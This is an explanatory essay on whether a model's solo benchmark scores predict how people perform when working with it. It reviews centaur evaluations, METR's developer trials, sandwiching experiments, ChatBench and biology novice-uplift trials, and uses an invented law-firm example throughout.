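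People did even less when Claude translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in August. Anthropic reports that Claude worked largely autonomously for eleven days, while people occasionally commented on priorities and wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem. The Navier-Stokes solution also needed little human help at the time, but according to Scientific American, it used an approach that two human mathematicians had originally developed. Someone could have correctly predicted that AI would become good at mathematics early without knowing which of these divisions of work to expect.

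A defender of the method can answer that the order of automation shows where people will still be needed. If AI masters diagnosis well before it masters surgery, a hospital can expect its surgeons to keep operating while AI does more of the planning. This helps with jobs that combine mental and physical work, but much less with contract review, where the lawyers and the model do the same kind of work. The method gives the firm good reason to expect a model that finds 90 contradictions by itself, perhaps well before 2031. But the firm can't work out from the computing power of a brain whether its lawyers would then find more contradictions or reject correct ones.

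## The case for testing people and AI together

The law firm could find out how its lawyers would do with a good model by giving them one and counting the contradictions they report. A test of the model alone leaves out much of what decides the result, such as which questions the lawyers ask, which correct findings they reject and when they stop reading for themselves. Some forecasters therefore think predictions about teams should be based on experiments with teams.

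Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, compared three ways of organising teams to check whether social science results are reproducible. People with AI assistance did better than AI-led teams, but no better than people without AI. Nobody could have predicted these results from how the AI scored when working alone.

### Centaur evaluations

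Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, proposed that AI researchers make much more use of "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together and receive one score. According to the project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, the designer of such a test has to specify a rule about who the human is and what training they may have, an interface that fixes what the person and the model can each see and do, and a scoring rule that includes limits on time and computation.

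The project summarises a team's performance with model i as

Y = fᵢ(K, L)

where Y is the team's result, K is the amount of text or computation the model may use, and L is the minutes of human time. Setting K to zero gives the human's result alone, and setting L to zero gives the AI's. The test can also show how much an extra hour of human time is worth. Here are some invented results for the law firm, in contradictions found out of 100:

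| Lawyers' time | No AI | Current model | Much stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 92 |
| 4 hours | 55 | 80 | 95 |
| 8 hours | 80 | 95 | 96 |

The second four hours of the lawyers' time add 15 finds with the current model but only one with the stronger model. A forecaster who had this table for several generations of models could see whether human time was becoming less valuable, and how fast.

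Haupt and Brynjolfsson want people and AI tested together mainly because they think that benchmarks influence what developers build, and that a field that tests AI only on its own will get systems that replace people. This also matters for forecasting, because team results could rise without any change in solo scores if developers started training models to be good partners.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, agree with the proposal and add to its aims. They say Haupt and Brynjolfsson want an economy in which human labour stays relevant. Kulveit and colleagues also expect team tests to encourage abilities that solo benchmarks neglect, such as asking clarifying questions and helping the user learn. They cite a 2021 study in which Bansal and colleagues found that making a model as accurate as possible on its own can make the team perform worse,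 because people struggle to predict what a very complex model will do.

The proposal to test people and AI together would keep solo tests, which are needed for systems such as self-driving cars. Developers would screen every model with cheap solo benchmarks and refine its teamwork on simulated users. They would recruit real people only when a system is close to release or when a field has no baseline yet.

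The obvious objections are that human participants are expensive and their results are noisy. Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers can share platforms and recruit crowds online, and that other sciences have long experience with variable human subjects. They concede that people's skill at working with AI is a particularly important source of confusion, and suggest learning to measure it first. They also rely partly on the simulated users to reduce costs, but acknowledge that these probably lack the biases, tiredness and emotions of real users. That would be a serious gap for the law firm, which needs to know whether a tired lawyer strikes out correct finds.

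Several groups have tested people and AI together. In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) gave 45 experienced programmers coding tasks with and without AI. AI models alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, people alone 18.89% and people with AI 31.11%. This is strong complementarity, but the researchers designed the tasks to produce it. They kept a type of task only if a widely used model solved at most 5% of the examples and no leading model solved more than 10%. They also added tedious work to slow down anyone without AI. The result shows that such tasks exist, but not how common they are or how long models alone will be unable to solve them.

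*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the best model at a task is also the best assistant. On seven work tasks, each model either did the job itself or wrote advice for a weaker model that did it. On five of the seven, the model that did the job best was not the best adviser. On three, the weaker model did better without any advice. The weaker model stood in for a person, and a panel of models judged the results, so they are only weak evidence about human-AI teams. People may also react to an assistant in ways a model doesn't. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark of labour-market tasks that draws on the centaur proposal, cites evidence that letting people give feedback to a system can lower their trust in it even as its accuracy improves.

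The Stanford group is still preparing its own evaluations, so forecasters who want measurements of ordinary professional work have to look at trials that other researchers designed for other reasons.

### METR's two trials of software developers

METR has run two randomised trials with experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these trials, in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average. A typical task took two hours, and a typical project had over a million lines of code.

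The developers first listed real tasks they wanted to do. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Because they fixed the list before the coin toss, using AI to write longer code or split one job into several couldn't inflate the result, as it can in studies that count lines of code or pull requests.

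The researchers measured the change in time as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so a task that took 60 minutes without AI and 30 minutes with it would have an S of −50%. The trial gave +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. AI had slowed the developers down, although they had expected the opposite and still believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

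Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, including the projects' high quality standards and the developers' limited experience with the tools, and found evidence that five contributed. They noted that AI might well help in other settings and later models might help in this one.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and over 800 tasks.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
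|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The time developers took with AI, relative to working without it, fell from 1.19 in the first row to 0.82 in the second, a drop of 31%. If both intervals are 95% intervals and their errors are independent, the drop could be anywhere from about 5% to 50%. So AI probably became more helpful to these developers within a year, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Both intervals from the second trial include zero effect.

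METR (2026) considers the second result unreliable for another reason. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks for which the coin toss ruled out AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI helps.

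An invented example shows why this bias gets worse as AI improves. A developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI saves six hours on each of four tasks and one hour on each of the other six, so it saves 30 of the 100 hours. If the developer holds back from the trial the four tasks where AI helps most, the trial measures a saving of only 10%. A year later, a better model saves six hours on each of seven tasks and one hour on each of the other three. The true saving has risen to 45%, but the developer now holds back seven tasks and the trial still measures 10%. In METR's trial, only a minority of developers and tasks seem to have dropped out, which limits the bias. But if participation keeps falling, a series of such trials could show no progress while teams get much faster.

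Some developers also ran several AI agents at once or switched to another job while an agent worked, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants can't choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them would probably refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise.

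### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys don't require people to work without AI. They are also cheap, while METR expects trials to become more expensive as working without AI takes more extra effort. In METR's May 2026 survey, for example, technical workers reported a median threefold gain in speed and a smaller gain in value.

METR has several reasons to doubt these numbers, besides the earlier trial in which developers misjudged AI's effect. Its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about that trial. METR also examined seven people who had claimed gains of at least tenfold on two measures of value. Two of them had public work it could check, and it was confident that both had exaggerated. Respondents' answers were fairly consistent with each other, and METR discarded just 3% for poor quality, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Only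 about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so the respondents may be unusual.

The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence because it had to estimate the salaries, and because employers rather than workers get most of the benefit when AI makes someone more productive.

A threefold gain in speed means tasks take 67% less time, whereas the second trial's central estimates were 4% and 18% less. The survey came a few months later and covered different people, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The trial's figures are probably too low and the survey's too high, so forecasters have a very wide range even for the present.

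### Repeating one trial with many models

Developers who refuse to work without AI may still agree to use last year's model. Researchers can then keep the tasks and the kind of participants the same and vary only the model, which shows how team results change as models improve.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested people working with 13 different models. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, such as revising a financial report or assessing contracts with suppliers. After a practice attempt, each person worked with one randomly chosen model or with none, and experienced professionals graded the results. Having a model raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91 out of 7. People also took about 8% less time with a model released a year later. If that continued, a job that takes 20 minutes with a current model would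 take about 13 minutes with one released five years later.

This is far slower than the growth in METR's time horizons, which doubled every few months over roughly the same period. The difference in quality was even larger. The models' own work improved steadily with the computation used to train them, but the work of people using them didn't improve from one generation of models to the next. Merali infers that people stop once their work reaches a certain standard. The pay may have encouraged this, since a grade of 5 earned the same bonus as a 7. However, the average grade was too low to earn any bonus.

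The participants also had only a text chatbot with few tools, which probably hid some of the progress in newer models. AI raised earnings by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing, but only by $0.34 on tasks that needed several steps in other software. A consultant who could give such a task to a modern agent might gain much more, so the 8% figure is best suited to forecasts about people using chatbots.

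The rate also depends on the profession. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) reported an earlier trial of the same design with 300 professional translators, in which ten times as much computation in training the model made people 12.3% faster. Among the consultants, analysts and managers, the same increase cut the time by 6.3%. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others. A law firm would therefore need its own trial, with its own mix of junior and senior lawyers.

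Testing old models beside new ones makes it easier to extend a trend in team performance. The AI Futures Project's method needs measurements of uplift from several years, which hardly anyone has collected. A trial like Merali's can test models from several years at once, as long as developers keep the old ones available. It can't completely recreate the conditions of earlier years, because people using a 2023 model now have different habits from those who used it in 2023.

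A cheaper version would add one model at a time. The post *cyborg uplift studies* suggests keeping about 50 tasks that each take a person with AI an hour, and paying engineers to do them whenever a new model comes out. This would cost roughly $10,000 per model. Engineers will do a task faster if they have already seen it, so each task needs to go to someone new every time.

The post also describes two problems that are harder to avoid. First, a fixed set of tasks would keep measuring work that people no longer do. Engineers used to spend a lot of time building simple parts of web pages, for example, until Claude 3.5 Sonnet largely automated that work. Second, models may improve faster on easily checked work, such as METR's time-horizon tasks, than on other work, so the trial could overstate the general gain in speed.

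### Giving users practice

Future teams will have more experience as well as better models. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running trials of people using AI. One, who worked at an AI company, expected little uplift for a complete novice but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. Another complained that studies confuse how well people can use AI now with how well they will use the same model after a few more years of practice. Someone deciding whether to release a model usually needs to know how well people will use it after that practice.

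Training a trial's participants can make them more like those users, but most training has been brief. Merali's participants had one practice attempt, and METR checked that the developers in its trial could use the basic functions of Cursor. Researchers could instead recruit people who already use AI heavily, though they may differ from their colleagues in other ways. People interviewed by Paskov and colleagues also suggested measuring participants' skill with AI beforehand and balancing it between the groups.

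Some of the skill the law firm's lawyers would gain from six months of practice may become useless if later models need less careful instructions. But the lawyers would also learn which of the model's findings to distrust, and that determines whether they reach 95 or strike out correct answers.

### Sandwiching

Sandwiching tests what happens when the AI knows more than its users, which neither more practice nor a series of past models shows. It does this by pairing a current model with people who know less than it does. Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, as a way to study on a small scale how people might supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

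Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into an experimental method in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than typical people but worse than experts, so that its ability is "sandwiched" between theirs. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or from anything the experts have written. At the end, the experts judge how well the non-experts succeeded.

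The law firm could let office staff with no legal training question its model for as long as they liked. Its senior partners would then grade the list of contradictions. If the staff did almost as well as the partners would have with the same model, the partners would have some reason to expect that they could supervise a model more capable than they are. The experiment also tests fairly directly John Wentworth's worry about clients who don't know what to ask an expert.

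*A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) summarizes an encouraging early result from Bowman and colleagues. According to that summary, their participants used intuitive strategies and did better with the model's help than either they or the model did alone. This is complementarity in a team whose AI is the stronger member.

Later researchers had more trouble improving on a simple conversation. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies that compared simple conversation with more elaborate ways of helping people judge a model's answers. The second study had more committed participants, who could search the internet freely to check what the model told them. The extra help did not improve overall performance in either study. The researchers concluded that it is hard to help people do better than a very accurate model, or better than someone who simply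 consults one. This suggests that Bowman and colleagues' success may not carry over to stronger models, which leave people fewer mistakes to catch.

More recent work has moved from answering questions to telling a model what to build. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a non-expert wants a piece of software but can't fully describe it or check the finished program. The model writes a document specifying what the software should do, and the researchers measure how close the result under the non-expert's supervision comes to what an expert could achieve. This is much more like how people use AI agents at work, where they often discover what they want along the way.

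Sandwiching could mislead a forecaster in either direction. A partner with 20 years of experience knows how to test a claim and which sources to trust, so the partner might supervise a model that knows more law better than the office staff can. On the other hand, expert graders can still recognise today's models' mistakes. A model that is better than every expert could make mistakes that no grader would notice, and the experiment can't include those.

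### Trials are slow, and models change

The main practical difficulty with team trials is that they take a long time. In February 2026 Righetti published lessons on METR's website from a trial that tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. The trial had 153 participants and found that AI had no significant effect on whether they completed all the core tasks. The laboratory work lasted eight weeks, and companies launched four new frontier models during the trial. Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so they can't run a trial like this for every model.

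Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months, and more often later, while benchmarks cover the models released in between. The trials would show how far the benchmarks can be trusted. Researchers could also keep a continuous record by recruiting new participants as models come out. This arrangement assumes that a company can still add safeguards after release if a trial turns out badly, which it can't do once it has let people download the model.

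Even running trials twice a year may be too slow when progress is fast. Time horizons grow about 1.8-fold between one trial and the next if they double every seven months, and 2.8-fold if they double every four. The results also take months to analyse and publish, and by then people are using newer models.

Money is less of an obstacle than many people assume. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. Most of that was a fixed cost, so adding another model is fairly simple once the participants are in place. Righetti had more trouble finding people who could organise the work, which took a team of four more than a year. Trials with expert teams would be harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is harder to define than success at a standard laboratory procedure.

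Paskov and colleagues' interviews suggest that such compromises are normal. The median study they discussed had 110 participants. One researcher who studied legal work used law students because practising lawyers cost too much, and the law firm might have to do the same. Another noticed during preparations that the model had begun refusing requests it used to accept, although its name hadn't changed. If a provider updates a model halfway through a trial, early and late participants use different tools. The interviewees want developers to guarantee access to a fixed version throughout a study.

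Trials may also underestimate what people will eventually do with the same model. In the biology trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, though showing the AI a photograph might have helped them find out what had gone wrong. Other companies may take months to build useful tools around a new model, and a trial that starts when the model is released will miss them.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to treat a single study as evidence about one combination of people, task and AI, not about AI in general. METR's first trial carefully measured one such combination and found that developers took 19% longer when they used AI, but a single result can't show how that effect is changing over time. METR's second trial could have shown this if developers had been willing to work without AI.

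The law firm can plan for this from the start by planting fresh contradictions in new contracts every six months and having lawyers with a known amount of practice review them with the current model and with the one from a year before. The first trial would give two points on the curve, later trials would add about ten more by the end of 2031, and nobody would have to work unaided. The lawyers' skill would still change, but because each trial includes an older model, the firm could separate much of that change from the improvement in the AI.

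## Does a model's score alone predict how people perform with it?

Testing a model alone takes the law firm days, while a trial with lawyers takes months. If the firm could predict from a new model's solo score how well its lawyers would perform with it, the firm could skip most of the trials. Such predictions would also help developers who have only weeks to decide whether a model is safe to release.

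### What the AI adds to what a person already knows

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define what a solo score leaves out. They consider someone who has to make a decision without knowing all the facts, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. Mistakes have a cost, and the value of a piece of information is how much it lowers the average cost for someone who makes the best possible use of it. If A is the AI's advice and H is what the human knows, the AI's value alone is

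v(A) = average cost with no information − average cost with A

and its added value is

v(A | H) = average cost with H − average cost with both H and A.

Higher benchmark scores are evidence that v(A) has gone up. But the doctor already has H, so the advice can improve the doctor's decisions by at most v(A | H).

Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of the value an AI adds to a person's work to the value it has alone can be any number from zero upwards. The ratio is close to zero if the AI detects only what a specialist has already seen in the same X-ray, but the same advice could help someone who can't read X-rays.

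Their example of a very large ratio is a disease that affects 0.1% of people. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. They use different evidence, so once we know whether a person has the disease, a flag from one doesn't make a flag from the other more likely. The table below shows the flags in a population of 100,000, of whom 100 are ill. In the last row, the AI instead uses exactly the same evidence as the doctor.

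| Flags | Ill people | Healthy people | Chance that a flagged person is ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the AI alone, or the doctor alone | 70 | 999 | 6.5% |
| From both, using different evidence | 49 | about 10 | 83.1% |
| From both, using the same evidence | 70 | 999 | 6.5% |

Suppose that missing a case is as bad as treating a healthy person, so the doctor should treat only people who are more likely ill than not. With flags from just one source, the doctor should treat nobody, and all 100 cases go untreated, as they would with no information. By this measure, the AI's value alone is zero. With flags from both sources, the doctor treats 59 people, 10 of them healthy, and misses 51 cases. That makes 61 errors instead of 100, so the AI's added value is 39 errors avoided.

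This calculation assumes that the doctor uses the flags perfectly. For people who don't, Amin and colleagues show that

realised benefit = added value − cost of using the AI badly.

The second term is how far the person's decisions fall short of the best ones they could have made with the same information. If it is larger than the first, the person would have done better without the AI. In the last row of the table, the AI's added value is zero because it only repeats what the doctor knows. A doctor who doesn't realise this will take the second flag as independent confirmation, believe that each flagged patient is 83% likely to be ill, and treat all 1,069. That makes 1,029 errors, including the 30 missed cases, instead of 100.

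The AI's hit rate and false alarm rate are the same in all three rows, so testing the AI alone would give the same result whether it prevents 39 errors or causes 929.

### The same questions with and without a person

The proof shows that a solo score can be badly misleading, but not how often this happens. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested this by turning 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of school and university subjects, into conversations. The questions covered mathematics at three levels, physics and moral judgement.

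For the main study, the researchers recruited 650 people online. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, which was either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Some people could use the chatbot straight away, and others had to answer each question by themselves first. The researchers paid ten cents for each correct answer and disabled copying and pasting, so people had to type their own messages. They also had each model answer every question 50 times on its own.

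A model's solo accuracy on a question only weakly predicted how much people improved on it when they used the model. The correlation was 0.26 for people who went straight to the chatbot and 0.27 for those who answered by themselves first. In each group, solo accuracy accounted for about 7% of the variation in improvement between questions.

Solo accuracy better predicted how often people ended up with the right answer, with a correlation of about 0.45. Some of the remaining variation is noise, because only a few people answered each question with each model. But Chang and colleagues calculate that even with this noise, the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if people with the AI had matched its solo accuracy on every question.

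People's room for improvement also affects the result. GPT-4o alone scored 99% on elementary mathematics and 97% on physics. People who went straight to the model improved from 78% to 92% on the mathematics and from 55% to 84% on the physics. The model was about equally good at both subjects, but the gain in physics was twice as large because most people could already do elementary mathematics. A forecaster therefore needs people's solo scores as well as the model's. Chang and colleagues used both to predict people's final accuracy and got correlations of 0.55 and 0.63, which leaves at least 60% of the variation unexplained.

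Much of the rest seems to depend on the conversation. Only 34% of cases went as a benchmark assumes, with the person asking more or less the original question, getting an answer and submitting it. People using GPT-4o also got some questions wrong that it always got right alone. In 36% of those conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer and the person submitted a different one. In the other 64%, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the person had asked a slightly different question or left out necessary information.

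People also sometimes got the right answer to a question that the model almost never solved alone. In nearly half of those conversations, the model had given the right answer, which suggests that the person's way of asking had helped. Overall, AI did more good than harm. Among people who first answered on their own, it led them to correct 54% of their wrong answers and to change 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

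These effects greatly reduced the difference between the two models. GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama when each worked alone. With people, its lead was nine points if they went straight to the chatbot and five if they answered first.

### Which solo score should the team beat?

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed the ChatBench data and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that compares a person's ability with a question's difficulty. Ho and colleagues used the same kind of equation to put models and benchmarks on one scale. Riedl and Weidmann estimated each person's ability separately for working alone and working with AI. After accounting for question difficulty, they found that Llama raised people's accuracy by 16 percentage points and GPT-4o by 24.

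People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that someone with a 50% chance of answering a question alone would have about a 69% chance with an AI that couldn't solve it, and 80% with an AI that could. They conclude that people were doing more than copying the AI's answers. They also report complementarity, meaning that people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. But Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4o alone did better than people using it in every subject except moral judgement.

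The two papers disagree because they use different solo scores. Chang and colleagues had tested the models in two ways. In the letter-only test, the model had to reply with just the letter of its choice, as on many public leaderboards. In the free-text test, it could write whatever it liked, as in a normal chat, and a second model picked out its answer. Averaging over all 396 questions gives these results:

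| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 58% | 61% |
| AI alone, letter only | 71% | 39% |
| AI alone, free text | 87% | 64% |
| People who went straight to the AI | 78% | 69% |

Riedl and Weidmann's main comparison uses the model's letter-only scores. People with GPT-4o beat those scores by seven points, but they trail the model's free-text score by nine. The free-text score is better for deciding whether to leave the work to the AI, because in practice the model would be free to write out its reasoning. So GPT-4o greatly augmented people's performance in this experiment, but did not produce complementarity.

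People with Llama scored higher than either people or Llama alone, whichever of Llama's solo scores we use. Nearly all of their five-point lead over Llama's free-text score comes from the moral questions, on which Llama alone scored 49%, people alone 79% and people with Llama 72%. On the other four subjects combined, people with Llama scored 69% and Llama alone 68%. The lead therefore came mostly from people relying on their own judgement where Llama was weak, and even there they did slightly worse than people without it.

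The choice of solo score also affects the claim about questions the AI can't solve. Riedl and Weidmann count a question as unsolvable if the model got it right less than half the time in the letter-only test. Llama's accuracy rises from 39% to 64% when it can write freely, so it can probably solve many of these questions in an ordinary chat. Some of the apparent synergy may just be people accepting the model's correct answers.

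Riedl and Weidmann use the free-text scores in a stricter analysis of cases in which the person and the model would each probably have been wrong alone. Teams still beat the more accurate of the two by 4.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.9 to 8.1). This looks like real synergy, although it is much smaller than the headline gains.

Even that could come from choosing well between two answers rather than working out a new one. If the person and the model each have a 40% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, at least one of them is right 64% of the time. Someone who always recognised the correct answer would reach 64% without any real collaboration. In the stricter analysis, only people well above average at working with AI beat this limit, by about seven points, with an interval that starts just above zero. This is weak evidence that some people and models can find answers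 together that neither would find alone.

To check their method, Riedl and Weidmann applied it to an older experiment in which 1,621 people either worked alone or saw fixed advice from an AI and could not reply to it. The advice helped when it was right, but people who saw it did worse than unaided people on all 23 questions where it was wrong. Riedl and Weidmann take this as a sign that synergy comes from conversation. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people in the older experiment always saw a wrong answer when the AI was wrong, while in ChatBench a model that had failed the letter-only test might still have given the right answer in the chat.

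The reanalysis helps explain why solo scores predict so poorly. The correlation between people's ability alone and their ability with AI was only 0.34, so the best unaided performers were not always the best with a chatbot. The correlation was 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone instead of three, which gives a better measure of their ability. People did better with AI if their messages showed a sense of what information the AI had and what they needed to provide, but Riedl and Weidmann found no clear link between this and how well people did alone. Two law firms with the same model and equally good lawyers could therefore get quite different results.

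### When the work is less like a benchmark

In ChatBench, people and models answered the same short questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used harder problems and gave people much more time. Its 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments, and its eight benchmarks could all be completed on a computer. The longest tasks took up to 13 hours. Some participants could use several leading models from mid-2025, and others had only the internet.

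Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The researchers report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' ratios of right to wrong answers. On three of the four benchmarks that experts had also taken without AI, novices with AI did better than the experts.

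Yet the models often did better without the novices. On one benchmark, the models scored 49% alone, while novices using them scored 25%. On another, the scores were 61% and 42%. Most of the novices tried to check the models' answers, but people who get 5% of such questions right on their own have little basis for rejecting a model's answer. Novices who deferred to the models more tended to do better.

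The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Novices with AI scored 28% on it, while the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that conversation is especially useful on less structured questions. But they stopped collecting data on this benchmark early because a few participants found the questions online, so the result is weak evidence of complementarity.

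A developer who had only the models' solo scores would have correctly expected a large uplift but overestimated how well the novices would do. This is only partly reassuring about misuse, because a novice who learned to give the whole question to the best model and submit its answer would get the model's score.

People who ask for medical advice also have the difficulty of deciding which facts to mention. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led study, tested 1,298 people on ten medical scenarios. They had to identify the underlying condition and choose what to do about it. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or another source of information.

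Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, but an exam question already contains the facts a candidate needs. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations between people and chatbots and found that people often gave the chatbot incomplete or incorrect information, and that the chatbots sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information too (Nature Asia, 2026). They concluded that the models were not ready for direct patient care, and that neither existing benchmarks nor simulated conversations predict the problems that arise with real users.

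The failure of simulated conversations matters because researchers hope to use simulated users as a cheap substitute for trials. Chang and colleagues' GPT-4o simulator at first greatly overestimated how well people would do, because it made too few human mistakes. After they trained it on real conversations, the correlation between its accuracy and real people's accuracy on new questions rose from about 0.4 to 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama. On the same questions, the correlations for the free-text solo scores were 0.49 and 0.61. The simulator was therefore clearly better than the solo score for GPT-4o but barely better for Llama, and it needed data from a human trial first.

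### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A model working alone can attempt an exam question but can't do practical laboratory work, so its solo score covers only the knowledge that such work requires. In the trial whose costs Righetti described, the research nonprofit Active Site tested how much that knowledge helps beginners. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

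They randomly assigned the 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models, then worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions. Assessors who didn't know who had used AI judged the results.

The main measure was whether people finished all the core tasks. With AI, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to finish, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Far fewer people finished than the researchers had planned for, so one or two more successes in either group would have changed the result noticeably, and the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

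Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This interval includes no effect, but under their model there is an 86% chance that the effect is positive. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. AI probably helped these novices a little, though less than many experts had expected, and a very large effect is unlikely.

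Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap between this result and the models' strong benchmark scores. Experts write the benchmark questions in precise technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice that an answer is wrong. The participants may also have used the models less effectively than they could have. On the one task with enough successes to check, however, people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone carry out a procedure teaches things that text does not.

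Physical work may not explain the whole difference between the two biology studies' results. Both studies used models from mid-2025, but their participants, tasks and measures of success also differed. To find out how much each factor matters, researchers would have to give the same people written and practical versions of the same task.

Models have improved a great deal since these experiments. ChatBench and the medical study used even older models than the biology studies. A newer chatbot might ask for a fact the patient forgot to mention, or work out what someone meant by a confused question. Active Site plans to repeat its trial as models and users' skills change.

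### Ceiling, ranking or forecast?

People with Llama outscored Llama alone, so forecasters who treat a model's solo score as a ceiling on what a team can do will sometimes be wrong. The solo score is a better approximation of a ceiling when the people know much less than the model. On college mathematics, for example, people scored 28% alone, GPT-4o scored 73% in free text, and people with GPT-4o scored 52%.

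A forecaster who also knows how people do alone can work out a different ceiling. Suppose the law firm's team can only choose between items on the lawyers' list of 80 contradictions and the model's list of 30. The team's ceiling is then between 80 and 100, depending on how much the lists overlap. If the model finds 60, the range is the same. The firm can't tell whether doubling the model's solo score raises the ceiling unless it compares the two lists item by item.

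Solo scores do better at ranking models, at least when the gap is large. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points alone and by five to nine points with people. If smaller leads shrink in the same proportion, a three-point lead alone would become about one point with people, which would be very hard to detect. Two models are too few to establish a rule, and the ranking can reverse when models advise someone instead of doing the task themselves. That happened on most of the tasks in CentaurBench, where a weaker model stood in for the person.

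Forecasting the team's result is harder. Chang and colleagues compared solo scores with the results of people using AI for each combination of subject and model. The letter-only scores differed from those results by 21 points on average, and the free-text scores by 10. Much of a forecast's error can therefore come from testing the model in a way nobody would use it. Even a 10-point error would be too large for a firm that needs to know whether its lawyers will find 90 contradictions.

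The firm can learn more from a solo test by looking at the contradictions that its lawyers usually miss. Suppose a new model finds 50 of the 100 contradictions, including 18 of the 20 that the lawyers usually miss. If the lawyers recognised every correct find, they would reach 98. In an earlier trial, they accepted four out of five of the model's correct new finds and kept all of their own. At that rate, they would accept about 14 of the 18 and reach 94. This estimate requires no new trial and comes much closer to measuring added value than the score of 50 does.

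The estimate assumes the lawyers will keep reading the contracts as carefully as before. If the new model is so good that they stop looking for contradictions themselves, they may no longer find their own 80. If they hand in its list without even reading it, the model's solo score is the right forecast.

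## Do people still add anything as the AI improves?

The law firm's current model finds 30 contradictions and its lawyers find 80, so the firm wouldn't let the model do the job alone. If the 2031 model finds 97, the firm will have to decide whether the lawyers' review still improves the list. Researchers have compared people, AI and the two together in many experiments, and the result depends heavily on whether the people or the AI did better alone.

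### Which partner was better to begin with

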